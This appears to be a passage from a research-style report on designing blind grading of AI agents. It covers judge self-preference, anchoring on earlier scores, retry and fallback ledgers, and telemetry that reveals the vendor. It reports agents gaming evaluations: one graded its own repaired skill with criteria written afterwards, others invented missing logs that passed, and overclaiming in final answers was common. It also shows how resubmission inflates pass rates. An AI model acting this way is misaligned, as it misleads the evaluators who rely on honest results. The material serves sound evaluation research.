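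All ten judges gave higher grades to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. Compared with their blind grades, six judges raised grades for work labelled as their own and lowered grades for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably raised grades for work labelled as their own, but did not reliably lower grades for the rest. GPT-5.5 only lowered grades for work labelled as another model's, by 0.34 points. Llama 4 Maverick lowered grades under both labels, but by less under its own.

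A smaller test gave a similar result, using 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten to even out their style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall grade by 0.20 points and the grade for novelty by 0.24, but it lowered the grade for feasibility by 0.12, which greater generosity alone would not explain.

Evaluators rarely tell a judge that it is grading its own work, although some systems do when a model reviews and improves its earlier answers. The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the effect, because it described each selection as one "made earlier as most useful" for writing a story. A judge that reads this about its own selection might treat it as a verdict it has already given and try to be consistent, rather than favour itself. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

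### Self-preference without names

Many early studies, including that of Koo and colleagues, defined self-preference as a judge choosing its own answer over others more often than chance would predict. This is a poor measure on its own, because a strong model should prefer its own answers when they are better. Comparing how the model and other judges evaluate the same answer is more informative.

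Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, based their main measure on this idea. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. The same eight models then acted as judges. For each question, a judge saw all eight answers without names and in random order, then scored and ranked them. Each judge had instructions not to try to identify the models.

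The measure is called Answer Rank Bias. For one question and one model *j*, it is

*D*ⱼ = (Σₖ *r*ₖⱼ) / (*J* − 1) − *r*ⱼⱼ

where *J* is the number of judges and *r*ₖⱼ is the rank that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s answer, with 1 as the best. The sum runs over every judge except *j*, so the first term is the average rank from outside judges. The second term is the rank from the model's own judge. Suppose Birch is one of the eight, and the seven outside judges rank its answer 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, for an average of 4. If Birch as a judge ranks the same answer second, its Answer Rank Bias for that question is 4 − 2 = +2.

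The average was +1.22 places with names hidden (95 percent interval 1.18 to 1.26), and it was positive for all eight judges. An answer can move at most seven places in a list of eight, so this is about 17 percent of the possible range. The average was similar without the scoring criteria, at +1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. The average was between +0.53 and +0.62 in 200 simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

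A model's Answer Rank Bias depends on how outside judges rank its answers as well as on how often it prefers them itself. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4 percent of its competitors, yet its bias was only +0.97 because most outside judges also put its answers first. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer to only 18.8 percent of its competitors, but its bias was still positive, at +0.32, because the outside judges ranked its answers even lower.

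Answer Rank Bias cannot show which judge's ranking is right. If a judge ranks its own model's answer second and the other judges rank it fourth, the judge may be biased, or its ranking may be more accurate than theirs. Doctors could help settle this, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed their blinded physician review when they published the results. The later section on changing what the grader is told discusses whether such measurements show a real bias.

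The researchers repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the name of the model shown on every answer.

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias, names hidden | Answer Rank Bias, names shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.98 | +2.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.26 | +2.17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.23 | +1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.98 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.78 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.76 | +0.78 |
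| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.71 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.22 | +0.16 |
| Average | +1.24 | +1.15 |

Showing the judges the names slightly reduced their average self-preference, by 0.094 places (95 percent interval 0.040 to 0.148). Among the individual judges, only Claude Opus 5's change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The names could have changed the rankings without changing Answer Rank Bias. That measure is the difference between how a model's own judge ranks its answers and how the other judges rank them, so any effect that all the judges share cancels out. If the name "Claude Opus 5" moved an answer up half a place in every ranking, both terms of the formula would fall by 0.5 and the result would stay the same. The swings that Saraf's team found were mostly shared, since all three judges responded well to "Claude" and badly to "Gemini". The small drop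 could also have come from the other judges alone. Claude Opus 5 already ranked its own answers first nearly every time, so it had almost no room to rank them higher. If its name made the other judges more favourable, its measured self-preference would shrink even though its own rankings had not changed.

### What judges write about the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an evaluator can detect a label's influence by reading the reasons a judge gives for its verdict. The researchers gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and asked them to choose one text from each pair and briefly explain why. Each pair was followed by two statements about the sources of the texts, for example that a human author had written the first and a language model had generated the second. The researchers then swapped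 the statements and asked again.

The effect is the difference between how often the judge chose the first text under one arrangement and under the other. If a judge picks the first story in 70 of 100 pairs when it is attributed to a human and in 45 when it is attributed to a language model, the shift is 25 points. For the stories, the measured shifts ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 points for Gemma 3 27B, always in favour of the text attributed to a human. The source appeared in 1.5 percent of Gemma's reasons for its story choices and in none of the other five judges' reasons. On the factual questions, it appeared in no more than 2 percent of any judge's reasons.

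Written reasons are also unreliable because a judge can mention a label that has little influence on it. When the statements concerned the author's ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 46 percent of its reasons on the factual questions, but swapping the statements moved its choices by only 3 points.

These labels described kinds of author, not particular models, and the six judges are older than those in the story-selection and medical experiments. The prompt also asked for a brief reason, so an omission is only weak evidence that a judge was hiding something. Asking directly about bias may work better. When Ye and colleagues asked two models to look for possible sources of bias in judging prompts, Claude-3.5 identified 96 percent of the cases that involved model names and GPT-4-Turbo identified 48 percent. But identifying a name that could cause bias does not show whether it changed a particular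 grade.

### Why hiding names can leave self-preference in place

The story-selection and medical experiments seem to contradict each other. In the first, judges showed no clear preference for their own work until a label identified it. In the second, they strongly preferred their own work even without names, and naming the models did not strengthen that preference.

The difference is at least partly due to the material being judged. With a selection of ready-made sentences, a judge has little to assess except the combination. A medical answer also has wording, structure and a choice of evidence, and a judge may favour these in its own model's answers without considering who wrote them. It may also recognise its own style (see the section on indirect cues). In either case, a name would add little to what the judge could already get from the text.

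The gaps in quality also differed. Chae and colleagues deliberately paired selections that a judge had graded almost equally, which left the label as the only systematic difference. The medical answers were often far apart, with average ranks from 1.89 for Claude Opus 5 to 6.99 for Qwen 3.8 27B, and a small effect from a name would not reverse an order like that. Differences in quality cannot be the whole explanation, however, because five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, close enough for a name to change their order.

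The labels also differed in how clearly they identified the author. "Your own selection" explicitly identifies the work as the judge's own, while "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge knows that this is its name. Ansari and colleagues do not report checking whether it knew.

The results support removing names, but not relying on that alone. If Alder judges its own sales report against one from Birch, deleting both names doesn't remove any preference Alder has for reports written the way it would write them. Using a judge from another model family addresses that preference more directly. Another model from Alder's family may not be enough, since judges in the medical experiment ranked answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's judgment of its own answers, so it may overstate how much judges favor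 other models in their family.

Judges may have absorbed opinions about well-known models from their training text, which would explain why all three of Saraf's judges, including Gemini, marked Gemini down. Reputation cannot explain the effect of "your own selection", where no model was named. A tendency to favour anything described as one's own would explain that effect, but not why Gemini voted against posts that carried its own name.

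Neither account explains self-preference when there are no labels. One possible explanation is familiarity, since a judge may favour text it finds easy to predict. Chae's team doubt this because most of the apparent self-preference vanished under blind grading, even though each model had recognisable habits of selection. But choosing sentences is a different task from writing them, so their result is weak evidence about familiar prose. Another possibility is that a model writes what it considers a good answer and then grades by the same standard, which would favour its own work even if it didn't know who wrote it. Length is not a simple explanation, because models showed less self-preference on their longer answers to single medical questions but more on their longer consultations.

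None of these experiments showed a judge the same answers under all three conditions: with no label, with its own model's name, and with the words "your own answer". That comparison would help separate the effect of a model's reputation from the effect of telling the judge that the work is its own.

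## Retries, revisions and fallback to another model

A grader who cannot see the names Alder and Birch may still learn that the sales report was the third attempt. The attempt count doesn't show whether a new attempt followed a server error, a rejected report or a change of model. These events have different causes and matter for different reasons, so an evaluator has to separate them before deciding which to hide.

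### Four events behind one attempt count

The table adds one invented event to the spreadsheet run, a slip that Birch fixes before it delivers the report.

| Event | Example | Bearing on the quality of the report | Bearing on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after a provider fault | A server error ends Alder's first attempt | None | Counts against the service, not against Alder |
| Correction within a run | Birch adds up the wrong column, notices and fixes it | None, if the fix is complete | Shows how well Birch recovers, and perhaps that its instructions were faulty |
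| Resubmission after a rejection | The totals check rejects Alder's report and the software tries again | None on the content, but it affects how much an acceptance proves | Counts against Alder |
| Fallback | Birch takes over from Alder | None, but it settles whose work the report is | Counts against Alder and in favour of the service |

When an evaluation measures how capable Alder is, a provider fault is irrelevant to both the work and the model. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, applies this distinction to a set of electrical engineering tasks that a program grades. The benchmark software repeats a task after a dropped connection or an exhausted usage quota, but not because the agent gave a poor answer or none, since that would give the agent credit for the best of several tries.

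Events are sometimes hard to sort. For example, if an agent sends a request that is too long for the provider to process, the log may show a provider error even though the agent caused it.

### Papers with a past rejection

The clearest evidence that such history changes human grades comes from peer review. Some computer science conferences ask authors to disclose if another conference rejected an earlier version of their paper. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether knowing about a rejection makes reviewers harsher. The 133 reviewers were mostly students and recent graduates of leading US universities who hoped to become reviewers for ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers.

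The first page of every paper had a short checklist. For 68 reviewers, its only item was whether the authors had submitted their code. The other 65 also read in a second item that NeurIPS 2019, a similar conference, had rejected the paper. The researchers assigned the checklists at random and did not tell the reviewers that they were studying the effect of the second item.

Reviewers who saw the rejection gave an overall score 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95 percent interval 0.24 to 1.30 points lower) than reviewers who did not know of a rejection. On five-point scales, their scores were 0.46 lower for quality, 0.44 lower for clarity and 0.36 lower for significance. Their scores for originality were 0.21 lower, but this difference was not statistically significant in the main test. The two groups were equally confident in their scores.

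Both groups read the same papers, so the rejection notice caused the difference. It is harder to tell whether the difference was unwarranted, because a real rejection is some evidence that a paper is weak. In the weighted grade from the section on knowing the source, with *w* at 0.6, a drop of 0.78 means the reviewer expects a rejected paper to be almost two points worse (0.78 / 0.4 = 1.95). That is a lot to infer from one rejection, given that several controlled experiments cited by Stelmakh and colleagues found very little agreement between reviewers of the same manuscript. If reviewers infer that much, a paper that was unlucky at one conference would start at a disadvantage at the next.

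The reviewers were novices, and more experienced ones may react differently. The direction of the effect was not obvious in advance, since a reviewer might assume the authors had improved the paper after its rejection.

Showing reviewers a paper's earlier reviews can also help, by directing them to known problems and saving them time. In a survey of editors at general medical journals, 45 percent wanted authors to disclose earlier rejections and 24 percent were opposed. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that organisers who find that the history biases reviewers might withhold it only at first, so that reviewers form their own opinion before they see it. An evaluator of AI systems could do the same by recording the blind grade before showing the grader any earlier attempts.

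### Earlier attempts in a judge's prompt

Researchers who study LLM judges use the term refinement-aware bias for a related effect, in which a judge rates an answer differently when its input shows that the answer has been revised. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) suggested that judges might favour revised answers even when the revisions had improved them little, but described research on the question as limited.

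Ye and colleagues measured the effect by having six judges score improved answers to 500 questions with and without their revision history. Four judges gave slightly higher average scores when they saw the history, by 0.09 to 0.17 points. The other two, GPT-4o and ChatGPT, gave lower averages, by 0.24 and 0.29 points. The history included the original answer, so it also gave the judges more text to read. These small shifts may have little to do with knowing that the answer had been revised.

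*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) defines the bias more strictly, as rating identical content differently when it carries a label such as "this is the third improved draft". The paper uses this bias as one of seven starting points in an automated search for others, so it is more useful for its definition than as evidence of the effect's size.

A more direct test shows that an earlier low score can affect judges much more than a revision history did in the 2024 experiment. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 20 texts, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptable. In one condition they saw no history. In another, the prompt described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and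 stated a randomly drawn earlier score below 4.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

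The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. The two increases in acceptance could easily be due to chance. Averaged across the judges, scores fell by 0.05 points for code reviews and by 0.28 to 0.34 points for the other kinds of text.

The earlier scores were random, so nothing in the texts justified the lower grades. The judges had no way to detect this, and it might be reasonable for a judge to give some weight to a score that appeared genuine. But in real use, the earlier score would usually belong to an earlier version, and the agent may have fixed its faults since then.

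In a third condition, the text was labelled a revision in the prompt, with no score or attempt number. This label had a small effect in two follow-up tests of GPT-4.1. On one piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision label and 4.36 with the full history. The other test used 222 business messages that an older classifier had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of them with no history, 23.0 percent when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 11.3 percent when it also included the classifier's wrong label.

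Warning the judge to ignore the history had mixed results. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. On a separate set of business messages that the old classifier had labelled correctly, a false earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and the warning eliminated this loss on average.

A judge that can check the work for itself may still defer to an earlier verdict. In one example, an agent moved 200 rows into a database, and two judges with access to the database confirmed that every row had arrived. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that one judge gave the agent 0.99. The other, which had also received a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the run, gave the agent 0.70 and failed it.

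Evidence on attempt counts alone is limited. Kapetanovic and colleagues always showed the attempt number together with the earlier score, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. All eight of their judges are also older than those in the story-selection experiment. Of all the parts of the history, earlier verdicts have the strongest case for being removed from a packet.

### What a blind grader cannot allow for

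Hiding the retry history has a drawback that hiding a model's name does not. If an agent can keep resubmitting to a grader that wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad reports, and the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* bad reports gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that a bad report gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
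| 10 | 65% |

A blinded grader treats the fifth report exactly like the first, so she cannot become stricter as the attempts add up.

This can greatly inflate a system's measured success. Suppose Alder always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half, and the grader accepts 90 percent of good reports and 10 percent of bad ones. With one attempt per task, she accepts a report on 50 percent of the tasks, which matches Alder's true success rate. With up to five attempts, she eventually accepts a report on nearly all of the tasks Alder can do and on 41 percent of those it can't, which raises its measured success to about 70 percent.

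The number of attempts would be very useful to her, because bad reports fail four times in a row far more often than good ones. Under these assumptions, a report that she accepts on the fifth attempt is 729 times as likely to be bad as good.

In practice, a grader's errors are rarely independent. If a grader always overlooks the same flaw, a bad report with that flaw passes on the first attempt and other bad reports never pass, so the overall pass rate for bad reports stays at 10 percent however many attempts the agent gets. The rate can also exceed 41 percent if the grader explains each rejection and the agent fixes only the faults she noticed. An LLM judge may even pass an identical report that it previously rejected, because its verdicts can change from one run to the next. The judges that Ye and colleagues tested changed about one verdict in ten on the pairs from the model-name experiment,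 but only about one in a hundred on answers to maths and science questions.

The experiments give little reason to expect that graders who see the attempt count will allow for it suitably. When Kapetanovic and colleagues varied the earlier score between 1.0 and 3.9, GPT-4.1's new score for the piece of creative writing barely changed, but its new score for the summary rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one. Someone who knows the grader's error rate can calculate the effect of repeated attempts more reliably after grading.

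### A ledger beside the blind grade

The evaluator can keep the grader blind and record each attempt in a separate log, listing the model used, what ended the attempt and whether a check or a grader rejected the result.

The evaluator can then cap the number of attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad reports, a limit of two attempts keeps the overall risk of accepting a bad report at 19 percent. For a limit of five attempts to keep that risk at 10 percent, the grader would have to wrongly accept no more than about 2.1 percent of bad reports on each attempt.

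It also helps to use one check to decide whether the agent must try again and a different grader to score its final report. If 41 percent of the bad cases pass the first check within five attempts, and a final grader with independent errors wrongly accepts 10 percent of those, only about 4 percent pass both. The final grader sees one report per task, so the agent cannot get past her by resubmitting.

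Trashchenkov records how many attempts each result took and why the earlier ones failed, and reports success both with and without retries after infrastructure faults. An evaluator can do the same for revisions and fallback to another model. In this invented example, the software delivers one report for each of 100 tasks, and a blind grader marks each report as acceptable or not.

| How the software obtained the report | Reports | Accepted | Cumulative success rate |
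|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, first attempt | 60 | 54 | 54% |
| Alder, after a provider fault only | 10 | 9 | 63% |
| Alder, after a rejected report | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Birch, after fallback | 20 | 12 | 82% |

A reader who wants to know how well Alder works without second chances should use 63 percent, because Alder did not cause the provider's faults. The analyst, who only wants a sound final report, should use 82 percent. The grader did not need to know about any of these events to produce the figures.

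Errors in run records carry over into any ledger built from them. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined a public ranking of agents on a simulated airline's customer service tasks. The grading program ran only when a conversation formally ended, and one general-purpose agent often finished without formally ending the conversation. As a result, the program graded only 51 percent of that agent's conversations, and the ranking counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations under the same rules, the agent's success rate on tasks that used the database rose from 30 to 43 percent, which closed a 13-point gap with a rival built for that benchmark.

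In the same archive, the agent's list of actions also contained steps taken by the grading program, which replayed a reference solution to work out the correct result. Liu found these steps in 68 percent of 2,334 records, including 58 in which the agent had not used any tools. Anyone counting corrections from these records would partly be counting the grader's actions. A ledger therefore needs to identify who took each action and to distinguish a task that nobody graded from one that the agent failed.

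### Repairs that hide a defect

The analyst has little reason to care that Birch fixed a slip along the way if the report she receives is correct. Such a fix matters much more to an evaluator who is testing something the agent uses, such as its instructions. *AEVAL*, for example, tests skills, which are packages of instructions and code that developers write to teach an agent a particular task.

One of its test cases was a skill whose instructions gave the wrong names for three actions in another program. The agent's first call failed, so it corrected the name in its own script and completed the task. An evaluation based on the final result gave the skill a 100 percent pass, even though its instructions did not work as written. A user whose agent was worse at debugging might have found the skill useless.

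All ten of *AEVAL*'s assertions held for the corrected output, but its grader also recorded three errors in the first attempt and the agent's two changes. Under the first-attempt rule, the grader marked assertions such as "The skill's configured action names work without modification" as failed. In an earlier incident, an agent added a missing setting to the skill, ran it again and gave it full marks, using criteria the agent had written after seeing the corrected output.

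The third premise fails here because the repairs are the evidence of the defect. *AEVAL*'s grader took no part in the work and cannot change the files, but it still has to decide whether each success depended on a repair, which can be difficult after a long series of changes. The published evidence is a few cases, so it shows that repairs can conceal defects but not how often they do.

To assess both the result and the skill, an evaluator could use two graders. One would score the delivered output blind, while the other would read the transcript and list the repairs. The second grader would also need to set aside failures unrelated to the skill. When a computing cluster is unreachable, *AEVAL* reports an error and the test runs again, whereas a defect in the skill blocks the developer's change. Before *AEVAL* banned simulated results, agents sometimes invented the missing logs when a cluster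 was unreachable, and the invented logs passed.

### Fallback and the thing being graded

With fallback, the main question is whether the evaluator is grading one model or the whole service. In the example with 100 tasks, graders accepted 70 of Alder's reports and 12 of Birch's. There are at least three ways to turn this into a success rate:

| Method | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, with each handover counted as a failure | 70 / 100 | 70% |
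| Alder, with handed-over tasks left out | 70 / 80 | 87.5% |
| The whole service | 82 / 100 | 82% |

Leaving out the handed-over tasks inflates Alder's score, because Alder could raise it by giving up whenever a task looked hard. Birch's own rate of 60 percent (12 of 20) is misleadingly low, because it received only the tasks on which Alder had failed. An evaluator who wants to compare the models should run each of them on all 100 tasks with fallback switched off, but should leave it on when comparing services, because that is how customers will use them.

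The grader can stay blind to the fallback in either case, as long as the key links each packet to the model that wrote the report. If the key contains only the model that the software first requested, Alder will get credit for Birch's 12 successes.

When a public ranking lists a model "with fallback", readers also need to know which model is the backup, how many tasks it handled and what triggers the switch. A switch after a server error is not evidence about the first model's ability. But if the first model declined the task, a good answer from the backup hides a refusal that some readers will want to know about.

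Evaluators should settle these rules before they run the tests, because once they have the results they can choose whichever of 70, 82 and 87.5 percent suits them best. In *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026), experts write fallback policies and scoring guidelines in advance.

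## Cost, time, logs and when the grader needs them

The sales report took 15 minutes and 40 seconds, 305,000 tokens and $1.38 to produce. A grader who sees these figures might think better of the report because it seems to have taken a lot of work, or she might work out from the price whose model wrote it. But she needs the cost to judge value for money, and she needs some record of what the agent did to find out whether it cheated. Runtime data and logs are therefore harder to deal with than names, which hardly any criterion requires.

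### Effort mistaken for quality

People tend to rate work more highly when they believe it took more effort, a tendency that Justin Kruger and colleagues named in *The effort heuristic* (2004). In one experiment, readers who were told that a poet had spent 18 hours on a poem rated it higher than readers who were told 4 hours. The researchers found similar effects with paintings and a suit of armour, and the stated effort had more influence when the armour's quality was hard to judge. This fits the weighted grade, in which expectations count for more when the evidence is ambiguous. The effect may be less reliable than it first appeared, since Ziano and colleagues reported mixed results in 2023 when they repeated the poem and painting experiments.

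Seeing the effort behind a result can also raise people's opinion of it. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) describes experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. Participants sometimes preferred a site that showed its work while they waited over one that returned identical results instantly. An agent's log also displays work, so a grader who scrolls through eighty tool calls before reading a one-page report may rate the report too highly.

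Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on LLM judges that changes only the stated time, token count or cost and keeps the work the same. Researchers have run such tests with model names, authorship labels and earlier scores, so the experiment would not be difficult. The result is hard to predict. LLM judges are trained on human writing, which often praises long effort, and this could raise grades, but a high token count could also lower them by suggesting that the agent struggled. For now, the claim that apparent effort shifts an LLM judge's grades is a guess based on research with people.

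In the spreadsheet case, the totals would mislead a grader even if harder work did produce better reports. Alder's two failed attempts account for $1.17 of the $1.38 cost, 209,000 of the tokens, and 10 minutes and 35 seconds of the time. Nothing from those attempts contributed to the report except the error message that went to Birch.

### A price that reveals the vendor

Telemetry can also affect a grade by revealing the model's identity. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 tasks for testing agents, reports the average cost, token count and running time of seven models on its general tasks. The last column is cost divided by tokens.

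| Model | Cost per run | Tokens per run | Time per run | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 114,000 | 189 s | $5.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | 142,000 | 86 s | $3.31 |
| GPT 5.4 | $0.54 | 183,000 | 137 s | $2.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | 227,000 | 86 s | $2.25 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 89,000 | 53 s | $1.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 82,000 | 67 s | $0.61 |
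| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.07 | 237,000 | 204 s | $0.30 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the same time and cost nearly the same, but a grader could tell them apart by their token counts. Single runs vary around the averages, and the cost per token also depends on the mix of input and output, because providers usually charge more for output. A grader would therefore often confuse models next to each other in the table. She could still tell a model at $5.53 per million tokens from one at $0.30, which may be enough for her to expect better work from the expensive one.

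A grade that rises with the stated cost could therefore reflect either apparent effort or a guess about the vendor. An experimenter could separate the two by naming the same model in every condition and changing only the cost, so that graders wouldn't need to guess the vendor from the cost.

### What the K-Bench judges could see

K-Bench shows how evaluators decide what to hide from graders when they also want to grade an agent's conduct. Brueckner and colleagues at K-Dense, which runs an agent for scientists, carried out the evaluation in August 2026. They drew 200 user sessions at random from the company's traffic and took the first message of each, word for word, with any attached files. They kept the 178 requests that all nine models would carry out. Each model ran every request once in the same software, for a total of 1,602 runs. The requests had no reference answers, so three LLM judges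 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5) each scored every run from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions and overall.

Before judging began, the researchers replaced directory names with coded identifiers and removed the names of models and vendors from the agents' text. They also withheld the cost per token, because it can identify a vendor. The judges still had the request, the final answer, a list of every tool call, error and recovery, and the output files, which they could open but not change. On average, a judge opened four files per run.

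Judges needed most of this material to apply the rubric, which covered how efficiently the agent used its tools, how sensibly it recovered from failures, and whether it was honest about what had gone wrong. None of these is visible in a polished final answer. The files mattered too, because 767 of the runs produced none, including some where the user had clearly asked for one. The most common fault was overclaiming, where the final answer overstates the quality, completeness or certainty of the work. Judges recorded it in 31.4 percent of their assessments, and they could often detect it only by comparing the answer with the record.

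But the judges used one packet for all eight dimensions, so they scored how clearly the agent communicated after reading a list of failed commands, which has no bearing on that score. K-Bench never had judges score communication without the list, so we can't tell from its results whether the list affected those scores. Even with blinding, one judge measurably preferred its own runs, as discussed in the section on changing what the grader is told.

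### Longer runs and better work

Brueckner and colleagues also used the run records to compare effort with quality. The table gives each model's average score and cost, its median number of turns (steps in which the model responds or acts), and its median time in minutes.

| Model | Score | Turns | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.04 | 40.5 | 17.9 | $8.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.61 | 38 | 29.0 | $6.69 |
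| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.46 | 30 | 28.1 | $0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.17 | 13 | 20.3 | $1.11 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.96 | 9 | 4.6 | $0.38 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5.84 | 16 | 4.2 | $0.82 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 4.27 | 11 | 2.1 | $2.42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.86 | 2 | 2.1 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.78 | 7 | 3.3 | $0.40 |

Across all 1,602 runs, those that took more effort tended to score higher. The rank correlation with score, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.23 for turns, 0.27 for tool calls, 0.31 for cost and 0.33 for time. But within seven of the nine models, runs with more turns tended to score lower, with correlations from −0.08 for Nemotron 3 Ultra to −0.37 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. For the other two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the correlation was very close to zero.

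A small invented example shows how both patterns can hold at once. Suppose Alder is the better model and usually works for longer.

| Run | Turns | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Birch, short run | 10 | 5 |
| Birch, long run | 30 | 4 |
| Alder, short run | 40 | 8 |
| Alder, long run | 60 | 7 |

A straight line fitted to all four runs shows quality rising by about half a point for every ten turns, but within each model it falls by half a point. A grader who does not know which model produced each run, and who takes length as a sign of diligence, would expect Birch's long run to be about a point better than its short one, but it is a point worse.

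She would also be letting the model's reputation affect the grade again. In this example, long runs look good only because the better model produces them, so a high turn count is evidence of which model did the work. A grader who gives credit for it is marking the report up for coming from the kind of system that usually does well. Hiding the names but showing the turn count can therefore preserve some of the bias that hiding the names should remove.

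Brueckner and colleagues suggest that a long run by a given model usually means the model got stuck. The correlations within each model compare runs on different requests, so difficult requests could produce the same pattern. A model may take more turns on them and still do worse, and under either explanation a long run isn't a sign of care.

Cost is also a poor guide to quality. Muse Spark 1.2 cost more than twice as much per run as Kimi K3 and scored almost three points lower. GPT-5.6 Luna ran for about as long as Claude Opus 5 and scored nearly as well for less than a fortieth of the price. Nor do scores fall steadily as the rate of tool errors rises. Runs without any tool errors averaged 5.95, runs with an error rate of up to 5 percent averaged 7.47, and runs with a rate above 15 percent averaged 4.36. Brueckner and colleagues think many of the error-free runs attempted nothing demanding.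 A grader who marks down every visible error would penalise some of the best work.

These correlations do not show whether seeing the effort changed the judges' scores. The judges could see the list of tool calls, so part of the link between tool calls and scores could come from judges who were impressed or put off by a long list. To find out, the researchers would need to have the same runs scored again without the list.

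### What a grader misses without the record

Telemetry and logs can mislead graders, but *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks*, a workshop paper by Amazon researchers at the data-mining conference KDD 2026, suggests that showing graders only the finished work also has drawbacks. Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2026) collected 72 recorded runs by two agents that answer questions about supply-chain data. Human experts had labelled each run on five criteria, and 33 runs failed at least one. The researchers then graded the runs with two products that used the same judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. One product gave the judge the full record of the run, while the other gave it the agent's text and some added context.

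With the full record, the judge caught 30 of the 33 bad runs and raised false alarms on 4 of the 39 good ones. With text only, it caught 29 but raised 19 false alarms. The differences between criteria are more informative than the totals:

| Criterion | Failures in the set | Found with full record | Found with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct database query | 28 | 89% | 89% |
| Right tools used | 9 | 89% | 11% |
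| Accurate answer | 6 | 83% | 0% |

The text-only judge did just as well on database queries because the researchers had copied each query into its input. It did badly on tool use because its input didn't show which tools the agent had called. It also saw only descriptions of the tools' results, not the data itself, so it raised false alarms on 52 percent of the runs whose claims followed from the retrieved data. With the full record, there were no false alarms on these runs.

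The two products also used different instructions and scoring methods, so access to the record may not explain the whole gap. Some of the percentages are based on very few cases. The extra material also came with less consistent grading. In a separate test of repeated grading, the product with the full record reached the same pass-or-fail verdict every time for 82 percent of cases on average, compared with 92 percent for the text-only product.

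Even so, on the criteria where the record helped, the judge needed only parts of it, mainly the tool calls and the data they returned. The comparison does not suggest that a judge needs the model's name, running time or cost, although a full record may contain all three.

A separate experiment supports showing the grader selected parts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only the material it was shown. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that its retrieved passages did not give a cost. A judge shown only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three tries. When the judge was also shown the passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot, it flagged the error.

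The judge kept 98 percent of its ability to find errors when it saw only the most relevant 11 percent of the source material the system had read. Burying the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered its performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document was worse, raising false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. The researchers work for a company, Hosho. They tested judges on short texts with known sources, so the exact figures may not apply to long agent logs, and most of the numerical predictions they made from their theory failed. But the experiment gives evaluators a reason to show a judge only the relevant parts of the record, apart from any concern about bias.

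### Violations that a log does not make visible

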